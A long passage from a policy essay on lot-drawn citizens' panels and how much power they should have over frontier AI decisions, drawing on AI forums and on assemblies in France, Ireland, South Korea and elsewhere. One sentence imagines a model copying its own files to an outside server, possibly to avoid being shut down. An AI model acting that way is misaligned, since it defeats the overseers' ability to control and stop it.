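The clearest product change came from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer creators a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta promises to publish updates on what it does with the results, but it decides what counts as acting on them. All its forums have dealt with products and policies that Meta was free to leave unchanged.

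### The Belgian and Swiss panels

Belgium held its panel while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 people, who first met in February. Over three weekends, they produced nine messages. One was that AI should help workers, not replace them, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* says that members wrote a vision of what they did and did not want from AI, without specific recommendations.

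The government said that this vision would inform its own policies and the European Commission's. But the panel presented its report on May 25, four days after EU governments had given the AI Act their final approval, so its work came too late to shape the original law. The Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* acknowledged some gap between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

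The Swiss panel met for four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and that 177 people, about 2.5%, were willing and available. The 40 members made 20 proposals, more concrete than Belgium's. They called for a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions without people. No public authority had commissioned the panel or promised to respond, and EPFL describes the proposals as a basis for further discussion.

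### Few panels on frontier risk

Neither lot-drawn panel was asked how fast frontier AI should develop or what tests a model should pass before release. A five-week "AI Risk Inquiry" in early 2026 had a name closer to these questions, but Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) opens with the energy and water that data centres use. The inquiry had no power over any developer. In Edinburgh that spring, 99 people met for a day to discuss AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. They attended as stakeholders, not as a random sample of the public, and the meeting's report recommended holding a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

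The gap between what lay panels have done and what they can judge is partly due to who funds them. Companies have asked the public how a chatbot should talk, which they can change at little expense. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists when to release models and what risk is acceptable among the decisions now made by a small share of the people they affect. The project's work with Anthropic and OpenAI did not let the public make either decision.

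### How much members learn

Chang and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of AI with the same five questions before and after Meta's 2023 forum. These are the average shares of correct answers.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% |
| United States | 41% | 50% |

Participants made the most progress on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which is to state something false as though it were true. The share who answered correctly rose from 40% to 60% among German participants and from 34% to 50% among Americans. They learned less about how the technology works. After the weekend, 37% of the American participants could pick out an accurate description of it, and 24% knew what kind of data companies train language models on. On questions with a single right answer, fewer people chose "don't know" as scores rose,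 which suggests that participants were filling gaps in their knowledge more than correcting mistakes.

That is real progress for two days, and it showed up in three of the four countries on every question. It is still far from enough to judge a safety test unaided. A panel that met for several weeks would presumably learn more, but Huang and colleagues' trouble with their trial run suggests that explaining AI to people who have never thought about it takes more than a web page.

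Participants also became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points in each country, and the Swiss members moved in the same direction. They may have feared things that turned out to be unlikely, or the organisers' material may have been too optimistic. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home can show that the event changed their minds, but not which explanation is right.

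### Four tasks, four kinds of competence

The case for a panel depends on its task. The forum post that separates four tasks for an AI assembly makes its most confident claim about values, and the evidence broadly supports that claim. In Anthropic's experiment, ordinary Americans wrote rules that a company could train a model on, and they agreed with each other more than their politics might suggest. Votes on the typical statement split about 87 to 13.

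But both Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises let people endorse desirable goals without choosing between them. Someone could vote for a chatbot that was as helpful as possible and also never harmful, without saying what it should do when the two conflicted. Deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research requires choosing between such goals. Meta's forums are a better example to follow because they presented people with both benefits and drawbacks. A panel on frontier AI would also need help with very small probabilities, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in a million.

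Panels are least suited to diagnosing technical incidents. If a model copies its own files to an outside server, for example, engineers have to establish within hours whether it was following a badly worded instruction, had been hacked, or was trying to avoid being shut down. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) summarises the argument for leaving such work to experts, which is that scientific truth comes from evidence rather than agreement.

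Lay people can still help decide what the experts look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which for three decades has trained patients and included them in its technical work, where they advise on matters such as which outcomes a drug trial should measure. The memo proposes a similar role for people affected by AI in housing, hiring and bail. They would be chosen for relevant experience rather than at random, but a lot-drawn panel could do comparable work by saying which failures of a frontier model matter most to the public.

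An emergency leaves no time to convene a panel, so the panel has to recommend rules beforehand. It might recommend that officials be able to suspend a model for up to 14 days if there is credible evidence that it is helping with a serious attack, provided they publish their reasons within a week. Such a rule works for emergencies that someone has foreseen. If a model did something unforeseen, officials would either lack the power to stop it or interpret the rule so broadly that it covered almost anything.

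A panel could check afterwards whether officials had kept to the rule. Members would apply a known standard to past events, which is close to what juries do, and they would not have to hurry. The main danger is hindsight, because members who know that a model went on to cause harm may think the warning signs were obvious. They should first see only what officials knew at the time, and learn the outcome only after writing down a provisional judgement. This can't help much if the outcome has been widely reported. None of the AI exercises has tried such a review, and the mixed record of California's civil grand juries is a reason not to assume that members would do it well.

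### Secret evidence

Much of what a panel would want to know about a frontier model is commercially sensitive, classified or dangerous, but members often need a test's result more than its contents. For example, evaluators could tell them that 12 of 40 novices completed a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, compared with three of 40 without it, and leave out the instructions the model gave. Ordinary people can discuss whether that difference is acceptable.

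The summary isn't enough when the dispute is about what it leaves out. If the company replies that the novices could have found the same instructions in a textbook, members can't judge the reply without seeing both the instructions and the textbook. The best remedy is probably a second lottery to choose a few members who would get clearance, read the full file and tell the others whether the summary is fair. The rest of the panel then has to trust colleagues who can't explain their reasons, and the public has to trust the whole panel. A recommendation can still be useful under these conditions, because an official who has seen the file can check the recommendation against the evidence. A binding decision on secret grounds would be much harder to defend to a company or to anyone the model later harmed.

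### Decisions due within days

Belgium's panel took three months from its first meeting to its report. The Swiss panel took 16 days, excluding recruitment, and Meta's participants met for a weekend. Ter-Minassian notes that technology regularly outpaces democratic decision-making, and that urgent, high-stakes choices call for experts.

For planned releases, a notice period would remove much of the problem. If developers had to tell a regulator 30 days before releasing a model, a standing panel with trained members could hear the evidence over two weekends and still finish on time. Companies set most release dates themselves. A notice period would not help with an attack already under way, and it would do little for models that a company uses internally, which may have no release date. It would also be tempting to keep the same members for years because they already know the subject, even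 though long terms increase the risk of lobbying.

A fixed period also favours whoever can prepare first. A company could spend six months on its case and hand over 3,000 pages on the first day. The period should therefore start only when the evaluators confirm that they have what they need.

### Experts who disagree

Cross-examination in front of the panel can expose a weak argument, but sometimes two competent experts will still disagree afterwards. Members may not have to decide which of them is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in 100, another puts it at one in 10,000, and the panel will accept no more than one in 1,000. If members give the pessimist a weight of *w*, their own estimate is 0.01*w* + 0.0001(1 − *w*), which is below 0.001 only if *w* is less than about 9%. Members would have to be at least 91% confident in the optimist before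 approving the model, and they can judge whether they are that confident without resolving the scientific disagreement.

This method is easy to abuse. A campaigner who finds a witness willing to put the risk at one in five can make approval almost impossible, because members would then have to be more than 99% confident that the witness was wrong. A developer could instead look for experts who call the risk negligible, so that the panel hears no serious pessimist. Organisers can ask each expert how accurate their past forecasts were and what evidence would change their mind. But nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes from AI, so members would partly be judging who sounded sensible.

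### Who writes the briefing

Every exercise so far has depended heavily on its organisers for information and questions. The Swiss panel shows why this dependence is hard to monitor. The head of EPFL's AI centre gave the opening presentation and spoke again on the second day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and recommended long-term public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as one example. There is no sign that anyone steered them, and many panels without a university host might well want more research. But members' ratings are poor evidence of neutrality, because people can't easily notice what a briefing has left out.

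Meta had an outside committee vet its 2023 briefing and supply many of the experts, which is a sensible precaution. Letting the company's critics write part of the material would be a stronger one. Organisers could also test the briefing by giving half the participants one version and half another. With 100 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 14 percentage points, so the test would detect only a very slanted text. A forum as large as Meta's in 2023 could reduce that margin to about five points. If the company withheld a fact from the writers of both versions, neither version would reveal it.

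AI makes the problem worse. Everyone gets the same written briefing, so a critic can answer it in public, whereas a chatbot can privately give each member a different argument fitted to that member's worries. The company that made the chatbot may also be the one under review. The Swiss members deliberated without AI. That is probably the best rule for the sessions, but these members had almost two weeks at home between their weekends, and 70% of respondents to the organisers' survey had used ChatGPT or a similar tool.

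Organisers could instead provide a shared assistant and publish every question and answer. Members would then have less reason to ask elsewhere, and critics could check the replies for slant. The assistant would still have to run on somebody's model, and a rival developer would hardly be neutral about whether its competitor should have to wait. Software already plays a smaller part in Meta's forums, where Stanford's platform manages the speaking queue and encourages quiet people to talk. That seems much less risky than letting a model explain the evidence.

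### A bad recommendation and a bad order

When a panel with these weaknesses only advises, somebody else can correct its mistakes. OpenAI's public survey asked people about individual answers, while the company's reviewers could consider dangers that don't appear in a single answer, such as whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a large scale. If the participants' preferences had been binding, nobody could have made that check. But OpenAI could reject a good idea as easily as a bad one, and it had a commercial interest in the result.

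The right to reject a panel's advice only helps if whoever holds it can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a panel is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and a minister rejects half of its bad advice but also a tenth of its good advice. The minister prevents ten errors and creates eight, which leaves 18. If the minister rejected a fifth of the good advice, there would be 26 errors, and the public would have been better off if the panel's advice had been binding.

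A panel's order can be corrected only if someone has the power to do it and there is still time. If a panel wrongly delays a model, it can lift the delay when better evidence arrives, though patients may by then have waited months longer for a drug. But if it wrongly lets a company publish a model's weights, it cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

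## What became of citizens' assemblies that advised and those that decided

Outside AI, governments have asked lot-drawn panels about abortion, voting systems, carbon emissions and nuclear reactors. Very few of these panels had a legal right to decide anything, but some leaders promised in advance to follow a panel's verdict, and others put the verdict to a referendum.

### France's promise without a filter

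After the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot to find fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. In April 2019, he promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The assembly met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Its budget was €5.43 million.

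The French government blurred the difference between passing on a proposal and adopting it. In June 2020 Macron said he would pass on everything except three "jokers", according to The Connexion's *French President drops climate idea to lower motorway speed*. These were a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. In September his government told a member of parliament that he had committed himself to implementing the other 146, in a reply that appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de la Convention citoyenne pour la transition écologique*.

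Researchers disagree about how many of the proposals France adopted. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, counted the proposals included in the government's climate bill and its executive measures. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found that France had adopted 18 proposals unchanged and 26 not at all. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) contains the latest count.

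| Who counted | Adopted unchanged | Changed or adopted in part | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Time explains some of the difference. Graham Smith, who worked on the 2025 count, points out in Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies are real utopias* that ambitious measures often take years to become policy. But the first two counts agree closely on how many proposals survived unchanged and differ by a factor of three on how many failed, so much of the dispute must be over what counts as partial adoption. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. A count could fairly list that proposal as either modified or rejected. The government's own tally was generous.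 Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, listed 12 measures that ministers counted as wholly or partly done but had left out of the 2021 budget bill.

Macron promised no filter. The first column is the fairest test of that promise, and he did badly on it. The first two columns together are a better measure of the convention's influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention, which is some evidence that its members caused the change. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones.

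At their last meeting, in February 2021, the members gave the government 3.7 out of 10 overall and 2.5 for whether its response would meet the emissions target, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens' panel slams French government response*. Courant reports that some regretted voting against sending most of their proposals to a referendum. Macron did offer a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution, but both houses of parliament had to agree on a text first, and the Senate rejected the members' wording.

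Still, these proposals needed checking before they became law. Courant, who observed the convention, says that tables of about five people wrote the measures and presented them quickly to the other 25 in their group. Most members therefore voted on measures they had not examined. A speaker from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes with the whole assembly, while one from a think tank that wants a smaller economy had five. A June 2020 poll nevertheless found that 74% of French people approved of the main proposals, except the lower speed limit. This is evidence against Lafont's fear that a panel's views will drift from the public's, although poll respondents don't have to consider what each measure would cost them.

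The European Union still uses citizens' panels mainly for advice. On November 22, 2026, about 150 people drawn from all 27 member states finished three months of discussion on how to strengthen democracy, with AI among their topics. They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Commission can reject any of them.

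### A parliament that has to answer

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has made its duty to respond permanent. Under its parliament's 2019 decree, a council of 24 members, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects, and an assembly of 25 to 50 people discusses each one. Early assemblies dealt with care for the sick and elderly, schools that include disabled children, and housing.

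Members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister must then say which they will carry out and justify each refusal. Within about a year, they meet the members again to review what has happened. What France most obviously lacked was this second meeting, which gives a government that promises to "study" an idea a date on which it must explain itself. The duty also survives a change of government, whereas the French members depended on one president's word.

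Under Belgian law, a parliament can meet all these obligations and still reject everything. The region is also very small. If it drew one assembly of 30 people a year from its roughly 60,000 adults, someone eligible for 60 years would have about a 3% chance of serving. Members and politicians may well know each other, which probably makes it harder for a minister to give a lazy answer there than in Washington, so the same rule might work less well in Washington.

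### Panels whose proposals went to a vote

In 2004, British Columbia gave a citizens' assembly more than an advisory role. The Canadian province drew 160 people by lot, mainly one man and one woman from each electoral district, to consider how it should elect its legislature. The government promised beforehand to hold a referendum on any new system they chose, so the assembly had the power of referral, the third of the five degrees. Ontario copied the arrangement two years later. Ireland has held referendums after several assemblies, but its government decides each time whether to hold one and what the text will be.

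| Vote | Proposal | Support on the panel | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | New voting system | 95% | 57.7% (60% needed) |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The same system | 95%, in 2004 | 39.1% |
| Ontario, 2007 | New voting system | 92% | 36.9% |
| Ireland, 2015 | Same-sex marriage | 79% | 62.1% |
| Ireland, 2015 | Lower minimum age for presidents | 50% | 26.9% |
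| Ireland, 2018 | Legal abortion | 64% | 66.4% |
| Ireland, 2024 | Wider definition of the family | Government changed the text | 32.3% |
| Ireland, 2024 | State support for care | Government changed the text | 26.1% |

Only two of the eight votes changed the law. British Columbia's first referendum would have too if a simple majority had been enough. Researchers who surveyed voters there found that many who knew little about electoral systems supported the proposal because they had heard that people like themselves had written it. By the second referendum in 2009, the assembly had been gone for more than four years, and support had fallen by almost 19 points. If the assembly's decision had been binding, its 95% vote would have introduced a voting system that about 61% of voters opposed four years later. This is close to the situation Lafont warns about.

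Ireland's abortion vote is the usual example of a successful citizens' assembly. The 99 members heard evidence over five weekends, a parliamentary committee reviewed their recommendations, and the public then voted for change by almost the same margin as the members had. The assembly may have influenced politicians more than voters, about three-quarters of whom said in an exit poll that they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades, and the assembly gave them evidence that a mixed group of citizens would accept a more liberal law than most politicians had dared to propose.

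The defeats of March 2024 are harder to interpret. An assembly on gender equality had asked for a constitutional duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both in the home and in the wider community. The government instead put to voters a text that said the state would "strive" to support care within families. Campaigners for disabled people were among those who objected. The 74% who voted no rejected the government's version. A referendum can test a panel's proposal only if the ballot uses the panel's own wording, so nobody knows how they would have voted on the assembly's version.

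### South Korea's two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. By then, two new reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, were 28.8% complete, and the state-run operator had spent about $1.4 billion on them, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima, and a strong earthquake had struck less than 50 kilometres away the year before. Moon suspended construction for three months and left the decision to a lot-drawn panel. His government said it would accept whatever the panel recommended, as *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017) reported. The operator expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean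 units*.

A committee with no member from either side of the dispute ran the process. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the committee asked 20,000 people whether they wanted the reactors finished or scrapped or had not decided, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part. It drew 500 of these, matching the panel to the full survey on age, sex and opinion of the reactors. Matching on opinion corrected for a bias that ordinary quotas miss, since people on one side could have been more willing to take part. People who refused the first survey were still absent.

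The members then had a month to prepare:

1. They received a 70-page book. The committee wrote two chapters and each side wrote one, and half the copies printed the two sides' chapters in reverse order. Independent experts checked the figures but not the other arguments.
2. They watched 11 short lectures online and could send questions to experts from both sides.
3. They met for three days in October, in four sessions on general arguments, safety, costs and final considerations. In each one they listened to both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and put one question per group to each side.
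4. They filled in a final survey, and 471 of them voted.

The official result was 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% for scrapping them. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the raw votes as 275 to 196, or 58.4% for finishing, probably because the committee weighted the answers to match the population in the official result. Chance in who was drawn is unlikely to explain the majority, which was about nine points above half on either count, while the margin of error for 471 people is about four and a half points.

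In the committee's first survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to scrap them and 35.8% had not decided. Among those who had an opinion, 57% already wanted to finish them, slightly less than the share in the final vote. The month of study seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as everybody else. That should ease fears that panels swing wildly, but it also means that the panel reached roughly the answer an ordinary poll would have suggested.

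Kim and Yim found a sign that the last speaker influenced the members. When the survey asked what the government should do next, members' answers mentioned local people, companies or land 189 times, more often than the electricity supply. Compensation for residents had hardly come up during the month, but the opponents' final presentation, just before the vote, described families near another plant who were camping in protest and asking to be moved. Kim and Yim blame recency bias, the tendency to give the newest information too much weight. They had no comparison group that heard the speeches in a different order, so members may have cared about residents all along. The opponents lost the main vote despite their moving final presentation, which suggests that the bias affected the details of what members wanted more than how they voted.

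Other criticisms concern the design. Members complained that an hour was too short for ten people, especially when they had to spend part of it agreeing on a question. The Diplomat adds that the process gave little room to people who lived near the plant. They had far more at risk than members from the other end of the country but made up about 8% of the population, so a proportional panel would have included fewer than 40 of them. Some commentators thought that stopping construction beforehand had pressured members to scrap the reactors.

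Moon kept his promise and accepted the result, though it went against him. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked supporters of his election pledge to accept it too. Some anti-nuclear groups protested, but many others said they would respect it. Moon also kept his wider policy, and had some grounds to, because 53.2% of the members wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. His successor reversed that policy in 2022. The members' opinion on long-term nuclear use was not binding, but their verdict on the two reactors lasted because builders acted on it at once.

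The practice did not last either. When the government considered building more reactors in January 2026, it relied on two policy forums and ordinary opinion polls, in which 61.9% and 69.6% of respondents supported the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily.

This case most closely resembles a decision about frontier AI. The question was technical, the danger was hard to estimate, delay cost a lot of money, and members had to say yes or no. But engineers had been running reactors for sixty years and had a long record of accidents and near misses to draw on. The state-owned operator could not move its half-built reactors abroad. Both sides also had informed experts who wanted to win, whereas much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model belongs to the company that made it.

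### Gdańsk's threshold and Michigan's maps

From 2016, the Polish port of Gdańsk convened panels of about 60 residents, first on flooding after heavy rain and later on air pollution and civic life. The mayor made a similar promise to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of the members supported, but he could decide whether to carry out the rest.

The rule that a panel can bind the city only when it is nearly unanimous would have worked badly in the four referendum cases. The two Canadian voting systems had 95% and 92% support on their panels and would have become law, but voters rejected them in 2007 and 2009. Same-sex marriage, at 79%, and legal abortion, at 64%, would have missed the threshold, but both won clear majorities of the public. South Korea's verdict would also have missed it. Four cases can't establish a pattern, and voters are not always right, but these results suggest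 that agreement within a panel is a poor guide to public opinion, perhaps because members who have worked together for months come to see a subject the same way.

Michigan's redistricting commission has a legal right to decide, which the Gdańsk panels lacked. In 2020 officials drew 200 semi-finalists at random from the volunteers, with quotas, and party leaders in the legislature could remove up to 20 of them. A second draw picked 13 commissioners: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people tied to neither party. A map needs a majority that includes at least two commissioners from each group.

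The commissioners finished their maps in December 2021. Two years later, three federal judges ruled that the commissioners had drawn 13 districts in and around Detroit mainly on the basis of race, which the US Constitution forbids, and ordered new ones. The commissioners had binding power but deferred to bad advice from their own experts to aim for certain proportions of Black voters. The court corrected them only after Michigan had held the 2022 elections in the unlawful districts. If a court took two years to overturn a panel's decision about an AI model, the ruling would usually come too late.

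### Why the adoption rates are hard to compare

These cases don't show that stronger panels get better results, because the panels had different tasks. South Korea's president adopted the whole verdict, while France's government adopted between a tenth and a fifth of the proposals unchanged. But the Korean panel answered one question with two possible answers, and the French convention made 149 proposals, several of which would have cost powerful industries a lot of money. If the French members had been asked one yes-or-no question, their government might also have adopted their whole verdict.

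Governments did not assign these powers at random, either. A president is more likely to promise to obey a panel if he can accept either answer. Moon could accept an exception to his policy for two reactors, and finishing them spared him from writing off the money already spent. If governments made such promises only on questions where they had no strong preference, they would keep nearly all of them, and the high adoption rate would not be evidence of what happens when a panel opposes something the government badly wants. Macron's three "jokers" are better evidence of that.

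Governments also decide which subjects a panel may consider. They have mostly chosen local subjects, such as drainage, or subjects that politicians were glad to hand over, such as abortion in Ireland. One country's law could bind the companies and officials involved. No government has asked a panel to restrain an industry whose leading firms operate worldwide and whose foreign rivals would carry on. France came closest, because its panel proposed measures that would have hurt airlines and carmakers, which also compete internationally. The government rejected or weakened many of those measures.

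Members of these assemblies may have behaved as they did because they had so little power. Pénigaud de Mourgues found that members of the French assemblies formed strong emotional bonds, tried to include every point of view, and disliked any procedure that set them against one another, even a majority vote. Michigan's rule requiring support from all three groups is based on the assumption that such goodwill would not survive binding power. He also found that members were very compliant towards the organisers who looked after them. Such compliance affects the tone of an advisory assembly's report, but in a binding assembly it could give the organisers a good deal of unearned power.

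### What the public accepts

Unlike real panels, which were not given their powers at random, experiments can randomly assign which kind of panel each participant reads about. This separates the effect of a panel's power from that of its other features. But the experiments measure only perceived legitimacy, usually after participants spend a few minutes reading about an invented case.

Ordinary surveys show wide support for assemblies that advise. In late 2020 the Pew Research Center asked 4,069 adults in the United States, France, Germany and Britain about assemblies in which randomly chosen citizens debate national issues and make recommendations. Pew did not mention binding decisions in the question. About three-quarters or more in each country thought it important for their government to create such assemblies.

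Germans seem to prefer citizens' forums that advise to those that decide. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, by the political scientist Saskia Goldberg (2021), reports a conjoint experiment in which people compared invented forums whose features varied at random. These features included the forum's size, whether its members were drawn by lot or volunteered, and whether its decisions were binding. Averaged over many comparisons, the difference between the ratings of advisory and binding forums is the effect of power alone, and people considered the advisory ones more legitimate.

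French opinion looks different. While the climate convention's proposals were going through government, three in five people told pollsters that the convention could legitimately make proposals on the public's behalf. By February 2021, 55% thought governments should automatically carry out what citizens' assemblies recommended. The results may differ from Germany's because the French pollsters asked about assemblies in general, while the German experiment made people compare them. The February poll also came in the month when the convention's members publicly rated the government 3.7 out of 10.

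Support for binding panels also depends on what people expect them to decide. In a study published in 2023, the political scientist Jean-Benoit Pilet and three colleagues surveyed representative samples in 15 western European countries. Support for lot-drawn assemblies was highest among people with less education, people who doubted their own political competence and people who distrusted elites. This is encouraging for advocates, because elected governments often fail to reach these groups. But support also rose when people expected the assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted.

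What a government does with a panel's advice can also affect public support. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, also political scientists, tested this in 2023 on 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision that politicians had made alone. Others read that a lot-drawn panel had advised the politicians, who then either adopted or ignored its recommendations. Compared with the decision made without a panel, support for the political system was higher when politicians adopted all the recommendations and lower when they adopted none. A government that convenes a panel on AI and then ignores its advice may therefore be less trusted than if it had not convened one.

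A government would find it hard to satisfy the people in both the German and Belgian experiments. People in one wanted panels that only advised, and people in the other thought less of politicians who refused the advice. A leader who promises in advance to follow a panel, as Moon did, comes close to giving both groups what they want, but gives up much of the freedom to refuse.

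## One frontier AI decision under five degrees of power

How much that freedom to refuse matters is easiest to see in a single decision. The following case is invented, including its numbers.

A developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Parliament has set a danger threshold for such models. A model crosses it if access to the model raises the share of novices who can complete a hazardous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. The model then goes to a panel of 150 people chosen by lot, who vote by simple majority on whether the developer should release it anyway. The technology minister can also stop a release by order, whatever the panel thinks.

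Evaluators working for the regulator give the model to 200 novices, and 62 complete the task. In another group of 200 without the model, 38 complete it. The difference is 12 percentage points, just above the 10-point threshold, but the margin of error is about eight points either way. On this evidence alone, the odds that the true effect exceeds the threshold are about two to one. The developer says the model will speed up vaccine research. The panel votes 90 to 60 against release.

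### What happens next

If the panel can only give an opinion, the developer can release the model the day after the panel warns against it. The minister can step in but does not have to explain a decision not to. If the model then helps someone make a virus, neither can claim that nobody warned them, and the developer may have to answer in court and the minister at the next election.

Under a duty to respond, the minister has to publish a decision with reasons, say within 14 days. The minister might overrule the panel on the grounds that the result is within the margin of error and that the vaccine research justifies the risk. The minister is then accountable for a wrong decision, whether the mistake is allowing the release or blocking it. But the duty achieves little if the developer can release the model on day two, so the law would have to make the developer wait for the reply. Even this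 advisory panel could then delay the release by up to two weeks.

A panel with the power of delay can hold the release for six months. Parliament can end the hold early or turn it into a ban. If it does neither, the developer can release the model when the hold expires. During the hold, the evaluators can repeat the test with 1,000 novices in each group, which would reduce the margin of error to under four points. Parliament answers for what finally happens to the model. If the delay was a mistake, parliament answers only for failing to end it, and the panel members who imposed it no longer hold office.

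If the panel vetoes the model, neither the developer nor the minister can release it. The developer can submit a safer version. A court can check whether the panel followed the procedure, and parliament can pass a new law, though by then the model may be out of date. If the panel was wrong, no panel member can lose office over it, and voters can only blame parliament for creating the panel.

A panel that writes binding rules could lower the threshold to five points, require larger tests, and let approved laboratories use models that fail. The rules would bind every developer in the country until parliament or a later panel changed them, so a mistake would affect more than this one model. But the panel would no longer have to choose between allowing a release and refusing it. American officials took a similar middle course in June, when they let a list of trusted partners use Anthropic's Mythos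 5 before lifting the remaining restrictions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*.

### Which objections apply

The table rates five objections to the panel: authorisation (nobody gave it the right to decide), accountability (nobody can punish or remove its members), deference (outsiders must accept a decision they have no control over), representation (its vote may differ from what an informed public would choose), and competence (its members may misjudge the evidence).

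| Panel's power | Authorisation | Accountability | Deference | Representation | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Partly |
| Duty to respond | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Partly |
| Six-month delay | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Veto | Partly | Fully | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| Binding rules | Fully | Fully | Partly | Fully | Fully |

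Critics of binding panels may think it too lenient to say that the objection about authorisation applies only "partly" to the veto. It applies partly because parliament chose the threshold and the panel declined to make an exception. If the evaluators had found a difference of eight points and the panel had blocked the model anyway, the panel would have replaced parliament's standard with its own, and the objection would apply fully. The objection also applies fully to a panel that writes rules, because that panel chooses the standard.

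*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes bodies with a veto over research. Its answers to the question "Who appointed these veto committees?" include elections or transparent appointments, appeals, public meetings and fixed terms. Choosing members by lottery rules out elections and appointments. Appeals would help with accountability, but if the appeal body could reconsider whether the risk was acceptable, the panel would no longer have a veto.

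The entry for deference in the last two rows is "partly" only because parliament can repeal the statute that created the panel. If a treaty or the constitution protected the panel, the entry would be "fully". Lafont might say that it should be "fully" anyway, since control that takes two years to use is of little use when a model is out of date in one. That objection is serious for the veto but weaker for rules, which last long enough for a new parliament to change them.

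Representation matters more under a veto because the vote count decides the result. If an informed public were evenly split, random sampling alone would produce 90 or more votes against release less than 1% of the time. If chance events in the discussion also typically moved the result by five percentage points, the probability would rise to about 6%. Neither figure accounts for bias in who volunteers. If 15 members had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the model could have been released. A minister who receives the vote as advice can consider the margin and these sources of error, whereas under a veto 90 votes against release have the same effect as 150.

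The entries for competence depend on what the panel has to do. In the invented case, the evaluators have already done the technical work. The panel only has to understand a margin of error and decide whether the vaccines are worth the remaining danger. A panel that writes rules also has to choose the laboratory task and the size of the test. If that panel chose only the acceptable level of danger and left the test to the regulator, its entry would fall to "partly".

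"Not at all" in the first two rows does not mean that the final decision is legitimate. In the invented case, a minister in an elected government can stop the release. Where no official has that power, or none will use it, an advisory panel leaves the decision to the company. Sam Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

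### Advice that binds in practice

Suppose the panel only advises, but polls show that 68% of the public agrees with it, and an election is four months away. The minister can legally let the release go ahead, but may feel too much political pressure to do so.

Experiments suggest that this pressure is real but differ on how strong it is. In the Belgian experiment that van Dijk and Lefevere describe in *Can the use of minipublics backfire*, politicians who ignored a panel ended up worse off than if they had never convened one. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, ran a similar experiment in Ireland. According to *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, the Irish study found only that the legitimacy a panel adds can disappear when a government ignores its advice. If the Irish result is the better guide, a minister who rejects a panel's advice loses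 only that added legitimacy, whereas the Belgian result suggests the minister would have been better off not convening the panel.

The pressure may also depend on who is on the panel. According to Van Dijk's *How minipublics can help democracy*, people are more likely to support a panel and its conclusions if they see its members as people like themselves. An advisory panel can therefore gain power by looking representative, even if its vote is a poor estimate of what an informed public would want.

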